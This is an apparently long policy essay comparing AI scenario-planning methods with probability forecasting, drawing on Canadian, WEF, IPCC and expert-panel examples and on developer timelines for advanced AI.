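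Policy Horizons writes that AI progress is accelerating and could move faster than decision makers can respond, but it does not estimate how fast AI will advance. Progress was quick enough that parts of the report were out of date before it was published. The report describes GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, as the model generally considered the most powerful, although developers had released stronger ones by 2025. This has little effect on the insights about bias and trust, but more on the security insight, which compares freely available models with GPT-4 Turbo to judge what criminals could do.

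The February 2026 scenarios draw on 20 insights, twice as many as the earlier report contained. Policy Horizons Canada asks readers which assumptions about AI they should challenge, but lists none. The assumptions in the table's last column are inferred from the events and policy implications in each scenario.

| Scenario | What happens | Assumption in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| AI everywhere all at once | AI in homes, schools and streets constantly makes decisions about people | People can refuse to share their data |
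| Wired for connection | People let AI companions advise them, manage their social lives and even become their partners | People rely mainly on other people for advice and company |
| Algorithms in the shadows | Institutions use cheap, unreliable AI, and its victims rarely find out who is responsible | Organisations avoid AI that often fails, and courts can identify who is to blame |
| Automation's ripples and riptides | Firms adopt AI, abandon it and adopt it again, while most jobs change without disappearing | Adoption advances steadily and raises productivity |

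The team illustrates the scenarios with comics and invented documents. In Algorithms in the Shadows, a woman with good credit applies for 22 flats and is instantly rejected each time. Her landlord's software has marked her down because a man enters her flat at night, but he is her brother, who looks after her son while she works. This future combines widespread use of AI with poor safety, which some British experts had thought unlikely. The Canadian version is believable because landlords choose the software and tenants suffer from its mistakes.

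None of the four scenarios states a year, and the date of 2035 comes only from two of the invented documents. One of them, a letter from a car insurer, refers to a faulty AI system the company used between 2025 and 2033. The harm could therefore have begun with AI already on sale when the report appeared.

Policy Horizons never mentions AGI in its scenarios, but it still judges how far AI will advance. People still check AI's work in the fourth scenario, and most jobs survive in some form. An official who expects AI to do nearly all office work by 2035 would have to test that belief with the Ottawa workshop's scenarios, because none of these covers it.

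### Crossing AI progress with workforce readiness

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) uses the pace of AI progress as one of two factors. The forum, a Swiss-based organisation that brings together business and political leaders, used the two-axis method. In this method, planners choose two critical uncertainties, allow two outcomes for each, and write a scenario for each of the four combinations.

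All four scenarios describe 2030, and they differ along two axes. One is the pace and scale of progress in AI's capability and autonomy, which is either exponential or incremental. The other is whether workers have the skills for an economy that relies on AI.

| | Most workers are ready | Few workers are ready |
|---|---|---|
| **Exponential progress** | Supercharged Progress: many jobs vanish, but new ones appear quickly | The Age of Displacement: firms automate faster than people can retrain |
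| **Incremental progress** | Co-Pilot Economy: AI mostly assists workers | Stalled Progress: a few firms and regions gain, and others fall behind |

Comparing scenarios in the same row shows how preparation could change the outcome at a given pace of progress. In The Age of Displacement, technology performs more than half of all work tasks, and close to 90 per cent in the most exposed sectors, while unemployment rises sharply. In Supercharged Progress, countries that invested early in training avoid mass unemployment, and some workers each oversee hundreds of "digital employees". This contrast supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that institutions matter as much as inventions.

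In the scenarios, the pace of AI progress matters too. Even where most workers are ready, the World Economic Forum expects exponential progress to push down wages in most sectors and make many jobs worse. In the Co-Pilot Economy, where workers are equally ready but progress is slower, productivity rises steadily and some wage gaps narrow. The scenarios are opinions, drawn largely from corporate strategy chiefs, and cannot prove that training would fail to protect wages. But they show that a group focused on the workforce thought it had to consider the speed of AI.

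The two-axis method is easy to explain and a group can apply it in a day, but it treats the axes as independent, which is a weakness here. Faster progress leaves less time for training, so Supercharged Progress is probably harder to reach than its equal place in the table suggests. That scenario requires countries to redesign education and retrain much of their workforce within about four years of the paper's publication. It also includes a breakthrough that brings AGI much closer, though the forum does not say when AGI would then arrive.

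Officials would also struggle to tell which of the four futures they were in. The forum tracks AI capability by the average score of the top five models on a test that combines text and images. That average was already 84.2 out of 100, which leaves too little room for further gains to distinguish exponential from incremental progress. The forum found no standard global measure of workers' AI skills. Unemployment and productivity are easier to measure, but officials could use them to identify the path only after the effects had begun.

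### If fast progress leaves less time to adjust

The speed of change can matter as much as its eventual size. Suppose AI changes the jobs of 40 per cent of workers so much that they need retraining. If this happens evenly over 20 years, 2 per cent of the workforce will need retraining each year, which colleges and employers might manage. Over five years, the figure rises to 8 per cent a year, and many people would probably lose their jobs before they could get a place on a course. A government that ignored forecasts of AI's capabilities could fail to notice that change was coming at the faster rate until people were already waiting for places.

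Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better AI does not necessarily spread faster, since the speed of adoption depends on organisations. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan said that AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but will often have to learn by doing real tasks inside organisations. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI timelines, then asked what would happen if AI could learn skills in fields with plentiful data and apply them where data is scarce. A firm could then use a new system without first training it on the firm's own work. One obstacle, according to the 2025 essay, is that much of a firm's knowledge is unwritten, and privacy concerns may stop the firm from sharing the rest.

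The reply is convincing for hospitals and railways, where mistakes can kill and regulators insist on trials. It is weaker for work such as programming, which is already digital and produces many results that a computer can check. A labour ministry could therefore plan for change to take decades in nursing but only a few years in software. Recent figures on business use fit both sides of the argument, because AI has reached most firms quickly but changed their work more slowly. According to the World Economic Forum, the share of businesses that use AI in at least one function rose from 55 per cent in 2022 to 88 per cent in the latest estimates, but only 23 per cent were expanding their use of AI agents.

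### When a few users are enough

Slow diffusion offers little protection against harm that a few people can cause. A single group could use AI to attack a power grid, whereas electricity could not transform industry until thousands of factories had adopted it. Policy Horizons Canada warns that AI could help people with little training write malicious software, and could guide swarms of cheap drones past air defences. It also expects capable models to run on ordinary devices, where authorities could not easily find them. Microsoft's Phi-3, released in 2024, performed about as well as GPT-3.5 from 2022 with roughly one forty-sixth as many parameters, the values a model learns in training. The critic on LessWrong regards biological weapons as the most concrete catastrophic risk of this kind.

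For risks such as engineered diseases, the date when AI acquires a dangerous ability matters a great deal, even if hardly anyone has adopted it. A health ministry preparing for these diseases would want to know whether AI could help an amateur make one in 2028 or not until 2045, and it couldn't learn that from a survey of how many firms use AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should make society more resilient instead of relying on control over the models. The Canadian insight about small models supports their view, because rules that cover only the largest systems would not apply to a small model running on a criminal's laptop.

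But defences have to spread too. A hospital that needs years to adopt a useful diagnostic tool may need as long to replace its insecure computers, and an attacker needs only one hospital that has not finished replacing them. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that institutions change slowly, governments that rely on resilience have to start well before the dangerous ability appears, so they still need to estimate when that will be.

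## The case for attaching probabilities

Suppose a health ministry is deciding when to replace its hospitals' insecure computers. Starting in 2027 makes sense if a dangerous AI system might well arrive within a few years, and waiting until 2035 makes sense only if that is unlikely. Either way, the ministry is relying on a rough probability, even if it never writes one down. Forecasters therefore argue that scenario writers should state their own probabilities. Officials who receive none will supply their own, usually with less knowledge than the writers and in a form that nobody can check.

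Describing likelihood in vague words can mislead readers. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30 per cent. In writing, they told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report expected readers to take this as a poor chance, but Kennedy took it as a good one, and the invasion at the Bay of Pigs failed.

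If officials treat every scenario in a set as equally likely, the probability of each depends on how many scenarios the set contains. When the British health department dropped two of the five scenarios, the implied chance of the fastest progress rose from 20 to 33 per cent, without any new evidence about AI.

### Joining scenarios to scored forecasts

*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) argues that every policymaker is a forecaster because every policy rests on a prediction, such as that sanctions will slow Iran's nuclear programme. Peter Scoblic, who writes on national security, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for testing experts' predictions, want governments to keep scenarios but connect them to forecasts.

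They argue that a wide set of scenarios can leave officials unable to act, and cite RAND's four scenarios for China in 2050, which range from triumph to implosion. A vivid scenario can also seem more likely than it is. People may think a war with China that begins with a clash in the Taiwan Strait is more likely than a war with China from any cause, even though the second includes the first.

Forecasts have the opposite fault of being too narrow. A forecaster's question must pass what Scoblic and Tetlock call the clairvoyance test, which means that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will AI become dangerous?" is too vague to pass. A question that passes, or nearly does, is whether the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations are publicly available, which is one of the nine questions behind the Centre for Future Generations'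 scenarios. But knowing the answer would not be enough for a minister to decide what to do.

Scoblic and Tetlock would link scenarios to probability forecasts through clusters of short-term questions. Each question would concern an event that is more likely in one scenario than in the others. For the scenario of a triumphant China in 2050, they suggested asking whether China would control the disputed island of Itu Aba at the end of 2020, and whether its economy would grow by more than 10 per cent in 2023. If forecasters raised their probabilities for most of the events in a cluster at once, the government would have a warning before any of them happened.

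The evidence for this proposal is mostly about the accuracy of forecasts, and Scoblic and Tetlock cite no trial in which a government that combined forecasts with scenarios made better decisions. In a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, Tetlock's best forecasters scored 30 per cent better than CIA analysts who had access to classified information. But Scoblic and Tetlock acknowledge that even the best forecasters do little better than chance on events three to five years away. In late 2026, scenarios for 2030 fall within that range, and an outlook to 2040 goes far beyond it.

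Finding questions that distinguish between the scenarios is also hard. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025's developments about as well as people who expected it later. A cluster of similar questions would therefore have done little to show which group was right about the longer term. *Future Indices*, from CSET at Georgetown University, describes an early attempt to link specific near-term questions to broad scenarios for technology policy. Its project, Foretell, forecast the answers by combining the judgements of a crowd.

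### A decision with and without odds

Suppose a government must decide whether to prepare for a sharp acceleration in AI progress. Preparing costs 10 and would prevent the entire loss of 100 that an acceleration would otherwise cause. These numbers are invented.

One way to choose without probabilities is to minimise the worst regret. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out in a given future than the best choice for that future would have.

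| | Progress accelerates | Progress does not accelerate | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Cost 10, regret 0 | Cost 10, regret 10 | 10 |
| Wait | Cost 100, regret 90 | Cost 0, regret 0 | 90 |

Preparing has the smaller worst-case regret, so a government following this rule would prepare whatever the odds. A government that minimises expected cost needs to estimate the probability, p, that progress will accelerate. Waiting costs 100p on average and preparing always costs 10, so preparing is cheaper only if p is above 10 per cent. If p is 1 per cent, waiting costs 1 on average, but a government following the regret rule would still spend 10.

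With two options and two futures, officials who use the regret rule to avoid giving odds will act as if the odds were even. If preparing costs C and avoids a loss of L should AI accelerate, the worst regret is C for preparing and L − C for waiting, so the rule favours preparing whenever C is less than half of L. A government that thought acceleration exactly as likely as not would make the same choice, because its expected loss from waiting would be half of L. The rule would therefore have officials spend 49 to avoid a loss of 100, even if almost nobody expected that loss.

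### What the AI Safety Report combined

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses both methods. It presents the OECD's four paths without probabilities and draws on forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded.

Several of these forecasts came from the panel described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). By late 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute had looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited researchers and staff of leading developers. It also surveyed 60 "superforecasters", most of whom had finished in the top 2 per cent of the intelligence agency's tournament, and 1,400 members of the public. Arvind Narayanan, who prefers to plan around AI's effects,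 co-wrote the paper.

Experts with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about advanced AI is common, made up 14 per cent of those invited but 28 per cent of those who answered. Employees of top AI laboratories made up 18 per cent of those invited but only 8 per cent of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for both imbalances, and the main results hardly changed.

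The AI Safety Report's figures on a possible acceleration came from a much smaller pilot, which METR (2025) ran with the same institute. The question was whether effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That would be three times the earlier pace.

| Question | Who answered | Median forecast | Spread |
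|---|---|---|---|
| Share of problems AI solves on the FrontierMath test by 2030 | Expert panel | 75% | A quarter said 60% or less; about 23% said 90% or more |
| Self-driving cars' share of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 | Expert panel | 20% | Middle half of the combined forecasts: 7% to 46% |
| Chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029 | 8 specialists in forecasting AI | 20% | On several of the pilot's questions, answers differed by orders of magnitude |
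| The same | 10 superforecasters | 8% | As above |

The combined range for self-driving cars reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement among experts. Across the panel's questions, each source accounted for about half of the variation. Even if the experts agreed more closely, a government would therefore still have a wide range.

Much of this detail did not reach policymakers. Bengio's team reported the medians for FrontierMath but not the spread, and called its problems "undergraduate-level", whereas Murphy and colleagues compare them to problems that might take a doctoral student several days. The team reduced the forecast for self-driving cars to a statement that their use would still be limited in 2030. It gave both medians from the pilot but did not mention there that only 18 people had taken part.

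In the invented decision, those two medians fall on opposite sides of the 10 per cent threshold, so a government would prepare if it trusted the specialists and wait if it trusted the superforecasters. The pilot also asked what participants would believe if AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose from 8 to 18 per cent, while the specialists' barely changed, from 20 to 20.5 per cent. After such a result, either group's forecast would lead the government to prepare. A high score on a test of day-long research tasks would have changed little, because many participants already expected such a score by 2027. Success on the month-long projects is therefore the kind of signpost that Scoblic and Tetlock recommend, at least for the superforecasters.

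The two groups still disagreed widely about the effects of acceleration. The pilot covered four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of world energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The specialists' median forecast was above 18 per cent for every event, and the superforecasters' was below half a per cent. They still disagreed when assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration. Both groups could therefore agree on p and still disagree about whether the loss was 100 or 1.

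Bengio's team did not combine the two methods. They gave no probabilities for the OECD's paths and reported little expert consensus on which was most likely. Readers also can't use the pilot's 20 per cent as the probability of the OECD's fast path, because that figure is about the speed of progress over two years, while the path describes what AI can do in 2030. AI could reach that level without a threefold acceleration.

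### When a number answers the wrong question

In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal points out that Murphy and colleagues asked their panel what percentage of its members would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events. The first version of their paper instead reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, which made the panel seem to have given odds for whole scenarios.

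The difference is easy to miss and can be large. An expert might believe that rapid progress has a 23 per cent chance, and expect 90 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 per cent if it does not. Her best forecast of the panel's vote would then be 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36 per cent. The institute corrected the wording after the criticism. It had chosen the question because a vote can settle it, whereas people may still dispute in 2030 whether progress was rapid. But at least one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question, so it is unclear what the 23 per cent measures.

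A later study came much closer to combining scenarios with probabilities. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), participants gave probabilities for three levels of AI capability in 2030, then forecast the American economy both overall and assuming each level. At one level, the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Middle half of answers for rapid |
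|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 economists | 39% | 47% | 14% | 7% to 20% |
| 38 superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% | 5% to 15% |
| 401 members of the public | 41% | 41% | 18% | 5% to 25% |

Even under the rapid scenario, the median economist expected annual growth of only 3.5 per cent in the late 2040s, compared with 2.5 per cent overall. The typical range under that scenario was 1 to 7 per cent. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the economy in 2050 mainly because they disagreed about the effects of very capable AI, and less because of disagreement about how soon it would come. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on effects. It also means a finance ministry would need odds on growth and employment within each scenario, as well as on the scenarios themselves.

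The results warrant some caution because 147 of the 4,866 experts the institute contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. Reweighting the economists by experience and region made little difference to most results, but it cannot correct for other ways in which people willing to spend that long on such questions differ from those who are not.

Stating probabilities, rather than using words such as "plausible", lets people score their forecasts and learn from mistakes. Murphy and colleagues asked experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. A common scoring method squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so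 lower scores are better. If it happens by 2040, an expert who said 81 per cent will score 0.04 and one who said 30 per cent will score 0.49. If it does not, their scores will be 0.66 and 0.09. One outcome says little about either expert's judgement, but a few hundred would show whose probabilities are more reliable.

### The climate panel's scenarios of 2000

Climate scientists had the same dispute 25 years earlier. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions to 2100, based on different assumptions about population, economic growth and technology. The IPCC described them all as equally sound and declined to name a most likely one. The next year it used them to project warming of between 1.4 and 5.8°C from 1990 to 2100, again without attaching probabilities.

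Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (*Nature*, 2001) that policymakers could not judge how serious the danger was without knowing how likely it was. He argued that if experts would not estimate the odds, less informed people would do it instead.

Two officials can both use the IPCC's range of 1.4 to 5.8°C and reach very different chances of warming above 4.5°C, depending on how they spread the odds across it. An official who thinks every value equally likely will put the chance at 30 per cent. Another, who thinks the middle of the range most likely and lets the odds fall steadily to zero at both ends, will put it at about 17 per cent. Within months of Schneider's article, climate modellers who wanted probabilities for future warming had given 35 of the scenarios equal weight, a weighting the scenarios' authors had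 never proposed.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped lead the work on the scenarios, replied in *Nature* that July. They argued that researchers in the natural sciences can often estimate probabilities from repeated measurements, but that future emissions depend on what societies choose. The twenty-first century happens only once, so researchers cannot count how often societies make each choice. Grübler and Nakicenovic feared that invented probabilities would present ignorance as expert opinion.

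Their point about choice is a good reason not to publish one fixed probability for each scenario, but a weaker reason to publish none, because forecasters can give odds that depend on a choice. *Probabilistic assessment of "dangerous" climate change and emissions pathways* (Schneider and Mastrandrea, 2005) estimated the chance of dangerous warming under different pathways, so that governments could see how their decisions would change it. Karger and colleagues likewise asked participants how six policies would affect growth and employment.

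Granger Morgan and David Keith, who worked on energy and public policy, took up the criticism in *Climatic Change* in 2008. They argued that detailed storylines make a few futures easy to imagine and so lead people to underestimate how differently events could turn out. They added that any single detailed scenario has almost no chance of coming true exactly, so its probability is useless. They proposed putting odds on ranges of a quantity, such as emissions in 2050, and asking experts how the result could fall outside their range. For AI, this would mean estimating the odds that a time horizon in 2030 will lie between, say, a week and a month, instead of the odds that "progress continues".

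The next generation of climate scenarios showed how people can treat a label as a probability when none is given. The highest of these pathways, RCP8.5, came from the upper end of published scenarios in which governments adopt no climate policy, but many researchers and journalists called it "business as usual". Most readers would take that to mean the most likely outcome. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* that the pathway required a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, while clean energy was becoming cheaper. They warned that presenting it as the expected future could make the problem look harder to solve than it was.

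Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended RCP8.5 later that year. They noted that the world's total emissions since 2005 had stayed within about 1 per cent of the pathway, and considered it useful for planning to the middle of the century. But a close match up to 2020 is weak evidence about coal use in 2080, and the IPCC judged in 2021 that the likelihood of such high emissions was low. Researchers could still use the pathway to test sea walls and harvests against severe warming, but it was a mistake to treat it as a forecast.

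Probabilities published in 2000 might not have been accurate either. Over the next decade, as China burned far more coal, global emissions grew about as fast as in the highest scenarios. Growth then slowed markedly in the 2010s. Experts would have had to revise their estimates at least twice, and a government that had committed to plans based on the first estimates would have regretted it.

### Where AI differs from the climate

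Probabilities look easier to attach to AI scenarios than to climate scenarios in one respect, because forecasters can find out they were wrong and adjust while their advice still matters. They can't check a climate forecast for 2100 in time to learn much from it, but they will be able to check many forecasts about AI within months, and the scenarios for 2030 within about four years.

In other respects, attaching probabilities is harder for AI than for climate. Well-tested physics connects emissions to warming, so climate scientists can estimate how likely a given amount of warming is at a given level of emissions, even when they cannot predict emissions. Researchers have no comparable theory connecting computing power to what AI can do, let alone to its effects on society. Morgan and Keith's remedy also requires an agreed quantity. Emissions are measured in tonnes, but the OECD's nine indicators,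 METR's time horizons and the British scores from 1 to 5 measure different things.

Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection about human choice is stronger for AI than it was for the climate. Emissions result from billions of decisions about cars, factories and power stations, and they rarely change much in a year. A few developers and two governments could alter the course of AI far more quickly, and they read the forecasts. If a forecast that gave dangerous AI a high probability frightened them into an agreement, the agreement would help to make the forecast wrong. The case for stating which policies a forecast assumes is therefore also stronger for AI.

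### Acting without agreed odds

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND gave the most developed argument for planning without agreed probabilities in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Under deep uncertainty, they argued, asking first what is most likely can trap people in a dispute that no evidence will settle, or push them into a plan that works well only if one forecast is correct. They would start from the plan instead. Their method, robust decision making, has four main steps:

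1. Analysts choose several possible policies and list the uncertain factors that could affect them.
2. A computer model calculates how each policy would perform in thousands of combinations of those factors.
3. The analysts look for policies with low regret in most of these futures, and identify the conditions under which each policy fails.
4. They redesign the policies to reduce the failures, then ask how likely the remaining ones would have to be to change the choice.

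The last step uses probabilities again, this time as a threshold. In the invented decision, preparing is the better choice if acceleration has more than a 10 per cent chance. The experts need to agree only on whether the chance is above 10 per cent, not on whether it is 15 or 60 per cent.

Redesigning the policy can make even that unnecessary. Lempert and his colleagues favoured plans that adapt, for example by setting a pollution target and relaxing it if the cost proves too high. Suppose the government spends 3 now on plans, legal powers and trained staff, and a further 8 only if a warning appears. With a reliable warning, the plan costs 11 if progress accelerates and 3 if it does not. The table gives the expected cost at the pilot's two medians.

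| Plan | At 8% (superforecasters) | At 20% (specialists) |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare fully now | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 8 | 20 |
| Two stages, reliable warning | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Two stages, warning comes too late half the time | 7.3 | 13.8 |

If the warning is reliable, both groups should choose the two-stage plan, so they don't need to settle their dispute over the odds. This is an advantage over demanding a probability at the start. The two-stage approach also suits measures such as an emergency shutdown plan, which a government can draft cheaply and put into effect later.

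But if the warning comes too late half the time, in those cases the government wastes the first 3 and also loses the full 100. The superforecasters would still prepare in two stages, while the specialists would now prepare fully at once. The government again needs to know whose odds to believe. It also needs the odds that a warning will come in time, which neither group in the pilot estimated.

Robust decision making is also harder to apply to AI because no one has a tested model of how a given advance would affect jobs or security. Its computer models work well for problems such as water supply, where engineers know how reservoirs respond to drought. Analysts can vary the equations as well as the numbers, as Lempert and his colleagues recommend, but they still decide which futures to include. If they include thousands of cases of runaway AI, cautious policies will look robust, and if they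 leave those cases out, waiting will. That choice is an implicit judgement of likelihood, which readers will find harder to see and dispute than a stated probability of 8 or 20 per cent.

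## Whose dates count: developers, outside researchers and expert panels

A government that wants to estimate the odds of advanced AI must first decide whom to ask, and the proposed dates are decades apart. The earliest come from developers. OpenAI reports strong progress towards a model that could advance AI research by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at Oxford in May 2026 that AI could help people make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize within 12 months, according to Mediafax's *Risc existențial. Anthropic avertizează că inteligența artificială ar putea depăși oamenii*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that in 2027 AI could handle tasks that take a person weeks. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, was more cautious in March 2025, putting AGI five to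 ten years away.

Outside panels give later dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expects AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, both assuming it arrives this century. In their first report on the same panel, in 2025, Murphy and colleagues noted that the vast majority of its forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023.

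Anthropic also compared its staff with the public in two surveys it published in October 2026. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 American adults.

| Who | When | Milestone | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, in advice to the White House | March 2025 | AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
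| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | AI helps people make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize | Possibly by May 2027 |
| Anthropic | 2026 | AI can do tasks that take a person weeks | Possibly in 2027 |
| OpenAI | Reported November 2026 | A model that can advance AI research | March 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2026 | A leading developer would rather lose its software engineers than its coding AI | Mid-2028 (median) |
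| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | March 2025 | AI with all the complicated abilities that people have | 2030 to 2035 |
| Anthropic staff | August 2026 | AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery | By 2030, according to 91% |
| American adults | August 2026 | The same | By 2030, according to 39% |
| Superforecasters on the institute's panel | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 (median, if this century) |
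| Experts on the institute's panel | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050 (median, if this century) |
| Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | Late 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 (median) |
| The same researchers | Late 2023 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2116 (median) |

No developer in the table gave a date for the panel's milestone. The panel's definition covers every mainly non-physical job, and AI research is only one occupation, so OpenAI could build its AI researcher in 2028 and the panel could still be right about 2050. Much of the apparent gap between developers and outsiders may therefore come from definitions. The rest could come from different models of how progress works, unequal access to information, or what each side gains by naming an early or late date.

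### How definitions move the dates

The AI Impacts survey shows clearly how much wording can affect forecasts. Its organisers asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2047. They asked others when machines could take over every occupation, and the median was 2116. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, yet the second wording produced a median 69 years later. The answers were also unstable over time, as the same two questions had produced medians of 2060 and 2164 a year earlier.

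The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is much more exact. A commercially available system must outperform an employee at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. A system that did this for lawyers, accountants and engineers but not for psychotherapists would not meet this definition. It would almost certainly meet the British government's test of human-level performance at most cognitive tasks, and might have done so many years before. In a footnote to the same post, however, the institute describes the milestone as beating "the top human performance", which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

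Its medians of 2050 and 2047 also leave out the people's doubts about whether AGI will come at all. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that it would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, a 25 per cent chance of arrival by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Multiplying each figure by 0.8 gives the chance without the assumption:

| By | If AGI arrives this century | Without that assumption |
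|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The even-odds date then falls between 2050 and 2065, at about 2057. This is approximate, because the two medians may belong to different people. By this estimate, a minister who quotes 2050 as the experts' even-odds date is about seven years too early. The same table gives a one-in-five chance by 2039, which a government planning a power station or a pension reform could hardly ignore.

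The institute also asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Experts could take years to agree, particularly under a definition that requires evidence from every office occupation, so the forecast date may be later than AGI's actual arrival.

### How past forecasts of AI turned out

Outside forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts spent four months answering questions about catastrophic risks and the technologies behind them. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that the superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025, while the experts had given it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that level in July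 2025.

When scored by squaring the error, those forecasts get about 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible score. Someone who knew nothing and said 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. This was probably not just bad luck, because both groups had also underestimated AI's results on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, and the superforecasters had underestimated them by more each time.

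Within weeks, an AI model also came close to or passed the year-end forecasts of the institute's newer panel. In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The actual figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model.

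People close to the subject were surprised too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR's own team had not expected AI research to speed up much in 2026, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. But the *AI 2027* team erred in the other direction, and judged that events had moved at about 65 to 75 per cent of the pace in its story.

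These results justify making outsiders' forecasts of test scores earlier. They are weaker grounds for moving up a date such as 2050, because a forecaster can underestimate how fast AI learns mathematics and still be right about how long it will take to outperform nurses' managers, judges and diplomats. Epoch AI also found that people with early dates for human-level AI predicted the developments of 2025 no better than people with late ones.

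The panel's members have at least been revising their views. The institute asked them twice, nine months apart, to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards rank 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, who had been furthest behind on the earlier questions, moved about twice as far as the experts.

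### Different models of progress

Suppose two researchers agree that OpenAI will have its AI researcher in March 2028. One expects AGI, as the panel defines it, by 2030, because she thinks thousands of copies of the AI researcher will soon solve the remaining problems, including AI's weakness at jobs with little data. The other expects it in 2050, because he thinks experiments will still need scarce chips and every profession will be difficult in its own way. They use the same definition and the same evidence, and disagree only about what will follow from automated research.

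This kind of disagreement can persist despite a lot of new information, as it did in METR's 2025 pilot. The nine experts Hobbs and colleagues interviewed for the OECD disagreed about what would bring further progress. Some expected further training by trial and error to make AI more creative, while others thought the present designs ruled that out. Some believed models could learn how the physical world works by combining text, images and sensor data, while others believed this would require a new design.

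Because polling more people cannot settle such questions, it is more useful for an official to ask each expert what result would change their mind, as the 2025 pilot did with its month-long research projects, and then watch for that result.

### What developers can see

Developers work with systems that outsiders will not see for months. In 2026 METR had a rare chance to check how much difference this makes. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic from the inside. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

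METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate rests partly on an index that combines many tests into one score. Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

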